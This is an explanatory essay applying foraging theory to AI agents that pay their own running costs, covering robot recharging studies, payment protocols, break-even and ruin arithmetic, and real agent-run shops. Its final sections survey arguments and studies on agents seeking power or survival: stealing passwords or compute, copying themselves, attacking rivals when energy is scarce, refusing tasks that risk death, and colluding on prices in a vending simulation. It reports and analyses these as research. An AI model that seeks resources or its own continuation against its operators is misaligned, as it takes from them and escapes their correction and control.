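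McFarland and Spier's robots chose between working and refuelling by multiplying their need for each by how available it seemed. Suppose a robot's need for work is 10 and its sensors rate the nearest work at 0.2, while its need for energy is 3 and the nearest charger rates 0.5. The product is 2 for work and 1.5 for energy, so the robot works. Once its need for energy reaches 5, the energy product is 2.5 and it goes to refuel. A robot close to a charger therefore refuels earlier than one far away. The rule fails if no charger is in view, because the energy product is then zero however low the battery gets. Spier fixed this by giving every resource a small minimum rating, which amounts to assuming that a charger exists somewhere.

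The robots came from an arena in Brussels that Luc Steels designed with McFarland. Its constant supply of electricity fed both the robots' charger and boxes with lamps on them. The robots' work was to push against the boxes, which dimmed the lamps for a while and left more energy for the robots. A simulation compared this decision rule with four others in many layouts, and the rule did well in all of them. Wawerla points out, however, that heading for the nearest resource also did remarkably well.

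### When to recharge

Many robots go to the charger when the battery drops below a fixed level. Wawerla compared this rule with a method based on the prey-choice rule. A simulated survey robot had to visit 20 points and could recharge quickly at a station or slowly from its own solar cells. At each point, the foraging method compared the energy per minute the robot would gain by going to the station now, including the detour, with what it would gain by going later. The table shows the robot's finishing time on one example route and how much longer it took than the best possible plan, on average, over 83,300 trials.

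| Strategy | Time on example route | Average extra time |
|---|---|---|
| Recharge below a fixed level | 6,955 s | 47.5% |
| Recharge if the robot couldn't visit the next point and still reach the station | 5,742 s | 12.8% |
| Maximise the rate of energy gain | 4,544 s | 0.6% |
| Best possible plan | 4,446 s | 0% |

The foraging method also worked well when the robot's estimates were wrong. When driving took up to 70% more or less than the robot had estimated, the method still needed only 1.6% more time than the best plan on average. It also needs far less calculation, because the number of routes that must be checked to find the best plan doubles with every added point.

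The marginal value theorem was harder to use. Wawerla built a simulated robot that collected pucks from patches, but because pucks arrive one at a time, the robot couldn't directly measure its current rate of gain. It also had no measure of the best average rate possible in its world, only of the rate it had achieved so far. He had it estimate its current rate, try different thresholds for leaving a patch, and gradually favour those that gave the best results. In the first set of trials, it collected pucks at 60% to 86% of the rate achievable with the best fixed threshold. Diminishing returns depended partly on how the robot searched. When it wandered at random, it kept crossing ground it had already cleared, but when it swept the patch in rows, its yield stayed roughly constant until the patch was empty.

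Wawerla and Vaughan (2008), in *Optimal Robot Recharging Strategies For Time Discounted Labour*, asked how long a robot should charge if its work loses value the longer it is delayed. In their main example, the value halves about every 38 minutes. For a robot that keeps returning to work, the best charging time was 1,219 seconds in theory and 1,170 in simulation, or about a quarter of a full charge. A robot with a single job should charge for about 2,873 seconds, because it won't get another chance to work.

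If the value of the work falls fast enough, the robot shouldn't save any energy for the trip back. In the simulated office, when the value halved in less than about five and a half minutes, the robot did best by working until its battery was empty and stopping for good. Wawerla and Vaughan give rescue missions as a case where this might make sense. Pacific salmon also breed once and die, but they pass on their genes by doing so. A robot's owner wants the work done and, as Wawerla and Vaughan put it, is indifferent to the robot's lifespan.

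### Learning to keep a need satisfied

The robots so far followed rules that people wrote for them. A machine can also learn to look after itself by reinforcement learning, in which it tries actions and repeats the ones that bring numerical rewards. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, define the reward as a reduction in need. They give each internal quantity *x*ᵢ, such as blood sugar or temperature, an ideal level *x*ᵢ\*, and measure the overall need, or drive, by the distance from the ideal:

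*D* = (Σ |*x*ᵢ\* − *x*ᵢ|ⁿ)^(1/*m*)

The reward for an action is the drive before it minus the drive after it. The exponents *n* and *m* set how steeply the drive rises. With *n* = 4, *m* = 2 and a single quantity, the drive is the square of the shortage. One unit of food then gives a reward of 9 to an animal that is 5 units short, because the drive falls from 25 to 16. The reward is 3 for an animal 2 units short and −1 for one that needs nothing. A learner rewarded this way has a reason to stop collecting food, whereas one that gets a point for every unit does not.

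Keramati and Gutkin prove that the behaviour that collects the most reward also keeps the body closest to its ideal state over time, provided that later rewards count for less than earlier ones. Without this discounting, the rewards along any path simply add up to the difference between its ends:

(*D*₀ − *D*₁) + (*D*₁ − *D*₂) + … + (*D*ₖ₋₁ − *D*ₖ) = *D*₀ − *D*ₖ

Without discounting, an animal that nearly starved and then recovered would score the same as one that stayed well fed throughout. Discounting lowers the score of an animal that goes short of food early, even if it makes up the shortage later.

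The theory also accounts for animals that act before they run short. In an earlier experiment, researchers gave animals a signal and then an injection of alcohol, which lowered their body temperature. Over eight days the drop shrank. On the ninth day the signal came without the alcohol, and the animals' temperature rose above normal because they had learned to warm up in advance. Keramati and Gutkin's simulated animals learned to do the same. *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning* has since applied the approach to feeding over longer periods. These simulations are of animals, not working robots, but they show how a machine could learn from a fairly simple reward to seek supplies before it runs low.

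### From foragers to software agents

Winterhalder, Lu and Tucker (1999), who applied the ideas about risk to human foraging, expected them to transfer to any behaviour with unpredictable outcomes and nonlinear consequences. An agent's server bill seems to qualify, since falling one dollar short can stop the agent just as falling ten dollars short can. An agent that sells services also resembles a forager in other ways. A group of customers is like a patch of food that yields less once the keenest have bought, and the time spent learning a new market is like the travel time between patches. Jobs are like food items, so an agent with a steady supply of good work should turn down badly paid jobs, however many it is offered.

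The clearest prediction to test, from the energy-budget rule, is that an agent near insolvency should take larger risks. If dollars replace the bird's energy units, an agent that needs $10 by midnight should prefer work that pays $8 on average, give or take $4, to work that reliably pays about $9. If it needs only $7, it should prefer the reliable work. A tester could keep the two jobs the same, change only the amount the agent needs, and see whether its choice changes. Under the gradual version of the rule, the effect should be strongest near the threshold. An agent that owes $1,000 by midnight has little to gain from either job, so a test that compared only rich agents with hopelessly indebted ones could miss the effect.

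The meaning of the agent's choice would depend heavily on its instructions. If it has been told to stay solvent, choosing the $8 job shows only that it can work out the odds, which is a capability. If it has been told to earn as much as possible and still gives up a dollar of expected income to improve its chance of staying on, that is some evidence of a propensity to preserve itself. Even then, the agent may only be protecting its future earnings, so the test should also include a job that ends that night.

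Some agents have less reason to gamble than a starving bird does. If Automaton's switch to a cheaper model cuts its bill from $10 to $7, the reliable work becomes the better choice again. An iLands agent goes dormant at zero rather than dying, so a shortfall is much less serious for it. The experiments above involved birds, wheeled robots and simulations, so the prediction is still a hypothesis for agents built on language models.

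### Where the analogy fails

The most basic difference is that animals have evolved to feed themselves and language models haven't. An agent won't necessarily care about its balance, although its developer may tell it to, and it may work out that it can't finish a job if it stops running. Selection could still play some part if people shut down agents that lose money and copy those that make a profit, as happens in some simulated societies of agents. A model has also learned from a lot of human writing, including stories about desperate gamblers and probably textbooks on foraging. It might take a risk when it is nearly broke because characters in such stories usually do.

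An agent may also have goals for which survival is of little use. An agent with one urgent task should spend its last dollar on finishing it, like the robot that did best by draining its battery. An agent whose task never ends has a much stronger reason to keep itself funded. A biologist can usually assume that an animal needs to survive, but to predict how hard an agent will look for resources, we have to know what it is trying to do.

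Copying violates several of the theory's assumptions. A bird can't search for one insect while it eats another, but an agent can run a second copy of itself to look for work while the first is busy. Some goods also don't run out, because an agent can sell the same piece of software any number of times. If a market keeps yielding at a constant rate *a*, then *g*(*t*) = *at* and the average rate *at*/(*T* + *t*) keeps rising the longer the agent stays, so there is no best time to leave. Copies also make each failure less serious. At a bill of $7, the erratic work leaves one agent short 40% of the time, but three copies with separate bills and independent incomes would all fall short only about 6% of the time.

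Theft fits the theory even less well. These models let a forager take whatever it finds, and they count only the time and energy it spends. A stolen password could bring an agent a lot of compute for very little of either, so a plain rate maximiser would use it. But the agent would be harming somebody and breaking the law, and it might be caught and shut down by its operator. A model could include penalties for these consequences, but someone would have to decide how large they are, and the prey-choice rule would still treat theft as acceptable whenever the gain was large enough.

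## Software agents that pay for their own running costs

To pay its running costs, an agent needs customers, somewhere to keep its money, and suppliers that will sell to a program. Suppliers are no longer much of an obstacle, because an agent can hold digital money and spend it on model calls, servers and data without anyone approving each purchase. Customers are much harder to find, and most agents whose finances are public have spent more than they earned.

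An agent might earn money by fixing faults in small websites. A customer describes a fault and pays $20. The agent pays for each of the many model calls it makes while reading the code, writing a fix and testing it. It also rents a server to run on and may pay for web searches and an email account. It keeps whatever is left of the $20 in reserve and will probably spend some of that on looking for the next customer.

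### How an agent gets paid and pays others

Banks ask for identity documents, which an agent doesn't have, so an agent with a bank account depends on the person who opened it. An agent can create a cryptocurrency wallet without documents, because the wallet is a pair of linked keys that a program can generate instantly. The public key is an address that anyone can pay into, and whoever holds the private key can spend the money.

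An agent with a wallet can pay for things through x402, an open standard that makes payment part of an ordinary web request. The name comes from code 402, "Payment Required", which the web's designers reserved long ago and hardly anyone used. Documentation from Coinbase, a cryptocurrency company, describes the process. Suppose an agent requests a page of search results that costs one cent. The seller's server replies with the price, an address to pay and the currencies it accepts. The agent signs a one-cent payment with its private key and repeats the request with the payment attached. The server sends the payment to a facilitator, a service that checks it. If the payment is valid, the server does the search and has the facilitator settle the payment by recording the transfer on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain together. The server then returns the results.

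The money moves only after the server has done the search, so a crash halfway through costs the buyer nothing. But the buyer pays before it sees the results, and no step checks whether they are any good. A seller can also ask the buyer to authorise a maximum and then charge only for what the buyer used. This suits model calls, since nobody knows in advance how long the reply will be.

Card fees make very small payments impractical. *The Agent Economy* (Xu, 2026) puts the usual minimum fee at 30 cents plus a percentage, so a one-cent search would cost more than 31 cents by card. Blockchain fees can be a fraction of a cent.

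So far agents have bought very little this way. Hodge (2026), in *Who's Actually Paying?*, an analysis for the blockchain-tracing company TRM Labs, counted about $52.7 million in 198.9 million x402 payments since May 2025, an average of 26 cents each. He then excluded addresses that paid themselves, bulk payments from one or two buyers, and sellers with fewer than ten buyers, which left $25.6 million, about half the total. He estimated that agents accounted for between 0.6% and 7.5% of that, and that they moved about $5,000 to $11,000 a month in 2026. The rest looked like payments by ordinary scripts, which leave the same record on the blockchain. These estimates depend on Hodge's assumptions about how agents behave, and he acknowledges that they could miss an agent that keeps buying the same thing from the same seller.

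### The break-even condition

Qu and colleagues call an agent self-funding when its expected revenue over some period, E[*R*], at least covers five kinds of cost:

E[*R*] ≥ inference + tools + cloud + transactions + retries

Inference is the cost of running the model. Tools are outside services such as search, cloud is rented servers and storage, transactions are payment fees, and retries are money wasted on failed attempts.

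Kryukov and Petrov (2026) tested AI models on programming tasks in Ruby on Rails, a popular toolkit for building websites. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 succeeded in 58 of 63 attempts for a total of $75, or $1.19 per attempt and $1.29 per success. If an attempt costs *c* and succeeds with probability *p*, a success costs *c*/*p* on average. The table applies these prices to an agent that completes one such job a day and takes payment by card. Its tool and server costs and 3% card charge are assumptions.

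| Cost | What it pays for | Per day |
|---|---|---|
| Inference | One attempt at the job | $1.19 |
| Retries | Failed attempts | $0.10 |
| Tools | Searches, email | $0.50 |
| Cloud | A small server | $0.50 |
| Transactions | 30 cents plus 3% of the price | $0.38 |
| Total | | $2.67 |

The agent therefore breaks even at $2.67 a job, far less than a human programmer would charge. But the table is based on a customer turning up every day. If the agent has to make ten sales attempts a day, and each uses as much of the model's time as a coding attempt, the break-even price rises to about $15 with one job a day, or about $95 with one job a week.

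Harder work also costs much more. In Android Developers' *Leaderboard Archive*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 28% of 30 app-programming tasks at an average cost of $375.70 for the set. That is $12.52 per attempt but almost $45 per success, of which about $32 is spent on failed attempts. The cost may be even higher for a real business, because the agent has to recognise its failures before it can retry them. Some tasks are also beyond a model however often it tries. In the Rails test, Fable 5.1 failed one of the 21 tasks on every attempt, and that task probably accounts for three of its five failures.

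Model prices are falling quickly. The Rails test cost $146 with Claude Fable 5 and about half that with its successor. Qu and colleagues cite a model, MiniMax M2.5, that reportedly costs about a dollar an hour to run. An agent using it around the clock would need $24 a day for the model alone. The average iLands agent spends about 23 cents a day, which would cover about 14 minutes. Cheaper models make it easier for an agent to break even at a given price for its work, but they also lower its competitors' costs, so that price will probably fall too.

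### The chance of running out

An agent can break even on average and still run out of money during a bad week. Let μ be its average daily surplus, σ the standard deviation of its daily results (roughly, how much they vary) and *W* its reserve. If each day's result is independent of the others, the chance that the agent ever runs out is roughly:

*P* ≈ exp(−2μ*W*/σ²)

To see why, let *X* be one day's result and choose a positive θ for which the expected value of exp(−θ*X*) is 1 (if *X* follows a normal distribution, θ is 2μ/σ²). The expected value of exp(−θ × balance) then stays the same from day to day, so it remains at its starting value, exp(−θ*W*). In the long run, the balance either reaches zero, where this quantity equals 1, or grows without limit, in which case the quantity shrinks to 0. Its expected value, exp(−θ*W*), is therefore the probability that the balance reaches zero.

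| Average daily surplus | Standard deviation | Reserve | Chance of ever running out |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2 | $20 | $100 | 37% |
| $2 | $20 | $300 | 5% |
| $4 | $20 | $100 | 14% |
| $2 | $10 | $100 | 2% |
| $0 | $20 | Any amount | 100% |

Halving the variation helps more than doubling the surplus, because σ is squared. An agent might therefore benefit from accepting regular work at a lower price, at least while its reserve is small. An agent that only breaks even on average will eventually run out of money, however much it starts with. With $100 in reserve and a daily standard deviation of $20, it has roughly a 60% chance of running out within 100 days and nearly an 80% chance within a year.

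Agents that make occasional large sales are especially likely to run out of money. Suppose an iLands agent spends 23 cents a day and has a 1% chance each day of selling a $25 report. It makes 2 cents a day on average, so it passes the break-even test. But if it starts with $10, the formula puts its chance of eventually reaching zero at 94%. Its money lasts 43 days without a sale, and it has a 65% chance of selling nothing in that time.

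The formula assumes that the average and the variation never change, that no single loss is enormous, and that nobody adds or withdraws money. Even under these conditions it slightly overstates the risk, because it treats the balance as stopping at exactly zero when it usually drops below. Correcting for this lowers the 37% in the first row to about 33%. A more serious problem is that the formula assumes each day's result is independent of the others. If an email provider closes the agent's account, the agent loses that day's income and the next day's, so the real risk is higher than the calculated one. An agent can reduce the risk by spending less when money is short. Conway Research's Automaton does this by switching to a cheaper model, which helps as long as that model can still do the work.

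Copies of an agent can also reduce their risk of running out of money by sharing it. Qu and colleagues describe three arrangements: each copy keeps its own wallet, all copies share one, or each keeps its own and passes part of any large surplus to the developer. Suppose four copies each have $100 and an average surplus of $2, with a standard deviation of $20. Alone, each has a 37% chance of running out. If they share a wallet and their incomes are independent, the chance that it ever runs out is 2%. Sharing helps much less if the copies sell to the same customers. It also means that a developer who can withdraw money from the shared wallet can stop all four copies at once.

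### What agents have earned

Among software agents, those that run shops have the best-documented finances. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI by giving it real businesses, set up a shop with Anthropic in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The shop was run by a version of Claude nicknamed Claudius and lost money at first. According to Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025), none of Andon Labs' agents had made a meaningful profit by then, even though staff regularly stepped in to help.

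The shop did better in its second phase. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that newer models and better tools largely eliminated weeks with losses, and the business expanded to New York and London. Some of the most useful changes were simple. Claudius could now always see what it had paid for its stock, and had to research prices and delivery times before making an offer. A second agent, acting as chief executive, helped less. It cut discounts by about 80%, but it approved Claudius's requests to treat customers leniently about eight times as often as it refused them.

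This is the strongest public evidence that an agent can run a business at a profit, but it doesn't show that Claudius could support itself. Its customers were mostly Anthropic employees, many of whom enjoyed trying to trick it. People stocked the fridges, approved every purchase and helped it when it got into trouble. Anthropic's account also omits the cost of running the models, which is the first item in the break-even condition.

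Shops open to the public have done worse. In April 2026 Andon Labs gave an agent called Mona, which runs on Google's Gemini, a $21,000 budget to run a café in Stockholm. Mona arranged the electricity, advertised for staff and obtained a permit for outdoor seating. After about a month the café had taken $5,700 in sales and used more than $16,000 of its budget (Landymore, 2026, *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*). Andon Labs hoped that this was mostly the cost of setting up, but by November that no longer explained the losses well. The café made fewer than ten sales on most days, and on many days running the model cost at least as much as the café took in, even before paying for wages, rent or coffee (Tuutti, 2026, *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit*).

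Andon Labs also has a shop in San Francisco, Andon Market, which an agent called Luna manages. The shop opened with $100,000 and had $60,000 left after five months, according to an SFGate article quoted in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). It was losing about $8,000 a month, roughly as much as all the agents in Hodge's estimate were moving through x402. Revenue was far below the cost of running the model. According to Lichtenberg's *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (2026), Andon Labs employs the shop's workers and guarantees their pay, so Luna does not bear all the risks of an employer.

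An online business doesn't need to pay rent or shop staff, but the agents that have tried running one have mostly earned very little. Build or Die's *Autonomous AI Agents with Real Budgets* describes a platform that gave each agent a server, a web address, an email inbox, a wallet and a starting balance, and charged it for every model call. An agent that ran out of money stopped. In the first season, an agent called theking sold information about cryptocurrencies to other programs at one cent a request. After 26 days and 464 rounds of work, it had ten partnerships and 49 paid requests from other bots, worth 49 cents at that price. The figures come from the platform, which has since taken the first season offline.

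Some agents haven't sold anything. Running Unattended's *A business with nobody at the desk* recorded 24 visitors on the second day of its experiment and no sales. The agent also found a rival AI business that offered similar products and reported no revenue after about 200 days. Two days is too short a time to judge Running Unattended, but the rival's record suggests that waiting longer may not help.

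Qu and colleagues mention a more successful agent that published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. That is about 10 cents a post, so the agent would have lost money if each post cost more than that to write and publish. Anyone can download Automaton, but that doesn't show that any copy has covered its costs.

### Where the money comes from

An agent's income from selling services is more likely to last than its income from donations. A customer who needs a website fixed may come back when it breaks again. Someone who donates to a struggling agent has less reason to give again, and will probably lose interest if thousands of other agents are asking too.

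Income from speculation is even less dependable. Hodge found that much of the money that moved through x402 in late 2025 was consistent with people creating meme coins, cryptocurrencies that people buy mostly to resell at a profit. An agent could cover its running costs with such money while enthusiasm lasted, but its income would reflect the market for coins more than its ability to do useful work.

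Sales driven by novelty are harder to separate from ordinary sales, because the customer does receive something. Running Unattended sells a $39 guide to running a business like itself, and tells buyers that the price also supports the experiment. A buyer might want the guide, the experiment or both. Selling the same guide on an ordinary website that didn't mention AI would give a sales figure to compare. Repeat purchases would also suggest ordinary demand, since most people need to see a curiosity only once. Novelty may not even produce a first sale. In the hour before one interview at Andon Market, two customers came in, took free pins and stickers, and bought nothing.

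Payments between agents need to be traced back further, because when one Build or Die agent earns money from another, the buyer may be spending a budget that a person gave it. If no money comes in from outside, the agents can only pass their sponsors' money among themselves, and model providers take a share of it with every call.

### Doing the work and running the business

Agents have become much better at paid work. The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) gives agents real freelance projects, including 3D animation, game development and architectural design, and measures how often the result is at least as good as a human professional's. In October 2025 the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026 Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3%. In April 2026 Qu and colleagues had used the 2.5% figure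 as evidence that agents would struggle to earn a living, and that part of their argument is now out of date.

The test leaves out the most difficult part of running a small business, which is finding a client with a clear request. Suppose an agent bids for $200 projects and wins one bid in 50. Each project it wins costs $12.52 to attempt, the average in the Android test, and clients pay only for acceptable work. If the agent succeeds on 2.5% of the projects it wins, it earns 10 cents per bid on average and spends 25 cents on the work, so it loses money even if bidding is free. If it succeeds on 41.3%, it earns $1.65 per bid, which leaves $1.40 to cover the cost of bidding. At that success rate, an agent that wins only one bid in 500 has 14 cents to cover the cost of each bid.

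The business could not work at the lower success rate, but at the higher one it might, if the agent can find enough clients. Nearly 60% of those clients would still receive unacceptable work, and some would leave bad reviews, so the agent would win fewer bids. An agent that could recognise its own bad work would do better to refund the client, or not bid for that kind of project.

Keeping accounts requires different abilities. Mona ordered 3,000 rubber gloves for a handful of staff, along with tinned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used. An Andon Labs employee suggested that it repeated orders because the old ones had dropped out of the text the model could read at one time. Better software can fix some of these mistakes, as it did when Claudius got a record of what its stock had cost. Mistakes about the law may be harder to catch. Claudius's chief executive was ready to agree a price for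 onions months ahead until an employee pointed out that American law bans such contracts. Claudius also tried to hire a security guard for less than California's minimum wage.

Andon Labs tests these abilities together in a simulation. In Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, an agent runs a vending machine for a simulated year and deals with late deliveries, dishonest suppliers and customers who want refunds. The score is the money it has at the end, averaged over five runs. Andon Labs estimates that a good human strategy would make about $63,000. In a competitive version, where rival models ran machines on the same street, Claude Opus 5 finished first with an average of $11,182, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). The two amounts aren't directly comparable because the rules differ, but the gap is large. The models also tried to fix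 prices, and GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price that it soon undercut.

Even an agent with a perfect score would not have faced much of what makes a real business difficult, including people who try to cheat it. Wall Street Journal reporters persuaded the agent running one of Andon Labs' real vending machines to give away its entire stock. Qu and colleagues point out that the field also lacks a thorough test of revenue and running costs together. Such a test could let agents look for their own customers, charge the agents for every model call, and subtract any money or labour that people contributed.

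### Proposals for an agent economy

Some researchers want to build an economy in which agents can trade without human sponsors. Xu proposes that each agent create its own digital identity, hold its own wallet and buy computing power and electricity directly from suppliers. Agents couldn't sue one another, so they would rely on smart contracts, which are programs on a blockchain that hold a payment and release it when conditions are met. For example, one agent could deposit payment for a calculation, and the program would release the money when a second agent supplied a mathematical proof that it had done the work.

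This works well for a calculation that a program can check, but less well for a logo or a market report, because someone both sides trust has to judge the quality.

Xu also suggests that an agent with no property could borrow against its reputation. If it didn't repay, its public score would fall and others would be less willing to deal with it. But in Xu's system an agent can create a new identity at any time, so one with a ruined reputation could start again under another name. The penalty would deter it only if a good reputation took a long time or a lot of money to build, which would also make it harder for honest newcomers to find work. Existing registries don't solve this problem because, as Hodge notes, they let people declare which agents they own but don't verify the claims, and most owners haven't registered.

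These proposals would make it easier for agents to pay one another and would lower the transaction costs in the break-even condition. They would save the website-fixing agent at most the 90-cent card charge on a $20 job. Mona and Luna can already take payments, but too few people want to buy what they sell.

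## Why an agent might take resources nobody gave it

An agent that can't find enough customers could still get money or compute by taking it. It might run up its operator's bill, use somebody else's machine without permission or steal a password. There are four main reasons to think an agent might try. Its operator may have told it to survive. Resources may help with almost any goal, so a capable agent would look for more of them whatever it was trying to do. Training may have rewarded it for finishing tasks without penalizing it for the resources it used. And agents that gather resources may last longer than others, and people may copy them more often, until most agents in use behave that way.

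The simplest reason is that the agent's operator told it to survive. An Automaton that looks for money, for example, is doing what Conway Research designed it to do. An operator can also give this instruction implicitly, as iLands arguably did by giving its agents falling balances.

### Why resources might help with almost any goal

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that having more space, time, matter and energy helps with nearly any goal, because all computing and physical action use them. Survival helps too. A chess-playing robot has a reason to avoid being switched off even if nobody designed it to value survival, because it can't win games while it is off. Omohundro called such tendencies drives and expected them to appear "unless explicitly counteracted". The philosopher Nick Bostrom developed the idea in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012)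 under the name instrumental convergence. He argued that agents with very different final goals would pursue many of the same means, including self-preservation and acquiring resources.

For resources, the argument needs four premises:

1. The agent has a goal and chooses the actions it expects to serve that goal best.
2. For most goals, more energy, compute or money makes success more likely.
3. The agent recognises this and has some way of getting more.
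4. The gain outweighs the costs, including the risk of getting caught and any harm to other things the agent values.

It follows that the agent will seek more than people gave it, unless someone prevents it.

The first premise is doubtful for language models in general, because they may pursue one aim in one conversation and the opposite in the next. It is more plausible for a model working on an assigned task, though perhaps only until the task is done.

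The second premise can hold even for small jobs, where it looks weak, because an agent that tries to make success as likely as possible can always use more resources. Fixing a broken link on a website takes very few resources, and a million dollars would hardly help, but a spare server might raise the agent's chances from 99% to 99.9%. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom imagines a machine told to make exactly one million paperclips. It never stops checking its count, because it can never be completely certain that the count is right.

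The third premise concerns capability and opportunity, and it becomes easier to satisfy as models improve and people give them more access. Most of the disagreement is about the fourth. If an agent's goal includes staying within its operator's limits, then stealing compute defeats that goal. Omohundro allows for this with his "unless". He identifies a pressure but says little about how strong it is or how hard it would be to counteract.

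### A theorem about optimal policies

Alexander Turner and colleagues proved something close to the second premise in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021). They worked with Markov decision processes, which are simplified worlds with a finite number of states, actions that lead from one state to another, and a reward for each state. An optimal policy is a rule for choosing the actions that collect the most reward.

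Suppose one action allows a larger set of possible futures than another, and the smaller set can be matched exactly with part of the larger one by relabelling the states. The theorem states that for most reward functions, the action with more futures is at least as likely to be optimal. "Most" means that if we take any reward function and shuffle its rewards among the states in every possible way, at least as many of the shuffled versions favour the action with more futures as favour the other.

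Take an agent that can switch itself off, which leads to one final state, or keep running and choose among *n* other final states. Only one of the *n* + 1 states carries a reward. Switching off is best if the reward happens to be on the "off" state, so the share of shuffles in which the agent should keep running is:

*n* / (*n* + 1)

With nine other states, that is 90%.

Money fits the same pattern if it brings more final states within reach. Turner and colleagues define power, roughly, as the best result an agent can get from its current position, averaged over many reward functions. If the reward for each final state is an independent random number, uniform between 0 and 1, the best of *n* rewards averages *n*/(*n* + 1). An agent that can reach 3 states can expect 0.75, one that can reach 9 can expect 0.9, and one that can reach 99 can expect 0.99. More options always help in this example,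 but the last 90 add only 0.09 in total, so a fairly small penalty or risk would outweigh them.

The theorem assumes that the agent behaves optimally in a finite world it fully understands, which no trained model does. It also describes what holds for most reward functions, but developers don't choose rewards at random. In the example, a developer who wants the agent to switch off can reward it for doing so. Turner and colleagues acknowledged that they had not proved real AI systems will seek power.

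Turner and Prasad Tadepalli later dropped the assumption of optimality in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend to Seek Power* (2022). Their result requires only that changing some parameter, such as the reward, can redirect the system from one outcome to many others. It covers a much wider range of learning systems, but it is still a count of possible parameter settings and doesn't predict which one a developer will end up with.

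### Two philosophical critics

J. Dmitri Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), asked what a perfectly rational agent would do if it had random desires. He found that such an agent tends to prefer choices that leave less to chance, that preserve its desires, or that give it more choices later. He found no general bias toward acquiring resources. If an agent has only one choice to make, a random desire is as likely to favour leaving a wallet on the pavement as picking it up. Gallow concluded that the three biases he found give only weak support to Bostrom's view that superintelligent machines would probably cause a catastrophe.

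Money is mostly useful because it gives its owner more choices later, so it seems that an agent biased toward having choices will usually also be biased toward having money, at least when it can get the money honestly. It is less clear that this bias extends to theft, since a thief who gets caught may have very few choices left.

David Thorstad's *What Power-Seeking Theorems Do Not Show* (2024) argues that the formal results fall well short of supporting the claim that AI systems would disempower humanity. An agent can keep its options open without reducing anyone else's.

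Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár tried to bring the theory closer to real training in *Power-Seeking Can Be Probable and Predictive for Trained Agents* (2023). They accept that training rules out most goals, but point out that many goals may fit the same training rewards and still lead to different actions in a situation that never came up in training. Under simplifying assumptions, they proved that an agent facing a new choice about shutdown is likely to avoid being shut down. How far this result applies to language models depends on how well they fit those assumptions, one of which is that training gives the agent a definite goal.

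The critics are persuasive about catastrophe, but a self-sustaining agent only needs to cover its bills, which doesn't require disempowering anyone. It might well take another $10 of compute even if the argument that agents would seek world domination fails.

### Training that rewards only the result

If developers score only the result of a task, reinforcement learning gives a model no reason to use fewer resources. Suppose an agent succeeds 80% of the time with one server and 85% of the time with ten. If success scores 1 and failure 0, training favours ten servers. If the developer also deducts 0.01 for each server, one server scores 0.79 on average and ten score 0.75, so training favours one.

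This explains extravagance better than it explains side projects. A successful attempt may include an action that didn't help, and training can reinforce that action along with the useful ones. Over thousands of attempts, the effect should mostly cancel out because the useless action also appears in failed attempts. But a rare action may not appear often enough for the effect to cancel out, so chance could reinforce it.

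In *Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer* (2025), He and colleagues looked for signs that reinforcement learning encourages intermediate goals. In one example, a model given the task of making money tried to copy itself. That fits the theory, although copying itself can also be a sensible way to make money.

### Agents that last and spread

Selection could produce resource-seeking agents even if no agent wants to survive. This requires that agents differ, that copies resemble their originals, and that agents which gather more resources leave more copies. Dan Hendrycks argued in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that competition between companies and between countries will meet these conditions.

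Suppose 1% of agents take extra resources when they can, and their number grows 5% faster each week than that of the others. After *w* weeks, the ratio of takers to others is:

(1/99) × 1.05^*w*

The two groups are equal after about 94 weeks, or less than two years. If the advantage is only 1% a week, it takes nearly nine years.

Whether selection favours agents that steal resources depends largely on who copies them. Companies can copy the agents that stay within their limits and delete the rest, much as farmers bred cattle for tameness. People would select for theft only if they rewarded profit without checking where it came from. They would have less control over agents that could copy themselves. Copies of an agent that run on the same model share its weights, so any inherited differences must lie in their instructions, notes and code. For now, the case that selection would favour theft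 rests on theory and on analogy with evolution.

### Drive, role-play or ordinary work

An agent might seek resources for at least three reasons. It may have a drive to keep running, be playing a role it learned from fiction, or need the resources for its work. Any of these could explain why an agent gambles when it is nearly broke, as foraging theory predicts.

Testers can partly separate these explanations by changing the situation. If the agent takes resources because its work needs them, it should stop when they are no longer useful. If it is playing a role, its behaviour should change when testers describe the same situation in less dramatic words. If it has a drive, the behaviour should persist through both changes, and should also appear when keeping the agent running conflicts with the task.

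Atsushi Masumori and Takashi Ikegami simulated several such conflicts in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025). They placed language models on a grid with scattered sources of energy. An agent used 2 units of energy to move and 1 to stay still, and died at zero. Reproducing took 150 units. The agents received descriptions of their surroundings and possible actions, but no instruction to survive. When energy was plentiful, they shared it and reproduced. When it was very scarce, some of the strongest models attacked other agents more than 80% of the time. In another test, agents were told to fetch treasure from beyond a deadly patch of poison, and the share that obeyed dropped from 100% to 33%.

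The treasure test is the most informative because it puts the task in conflict with survival. But an agent that turns back sacrifices the task only if it could otherwise have delivered the treasure before dying. The setting also resembles a survival story, with energy, death, offspring and rivals. Masumori and Ikegami attribute the behaviour to survival-oriented habits that models pick up from their training text, an explanation that is also compatible with role-play.

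### An economy of agents that need energy

A later experiment distinguished the explanations more clearly. In *AI Agent Economics*, Zhang and Shang (2026) built 24 small worlds, each with six identical agents that ran on either a GPT or a DeepSeek model. Each agent started with 38 units of energy, used 3 units a day plus 0.08 for every model call, and dropped out at zero. New energy came only from three computer-security puzzles a day, which yielded 14, 22 and 34 units when solved. Agents could send messages, hold elections and give one another energy, but they had no instructions on how to trade.

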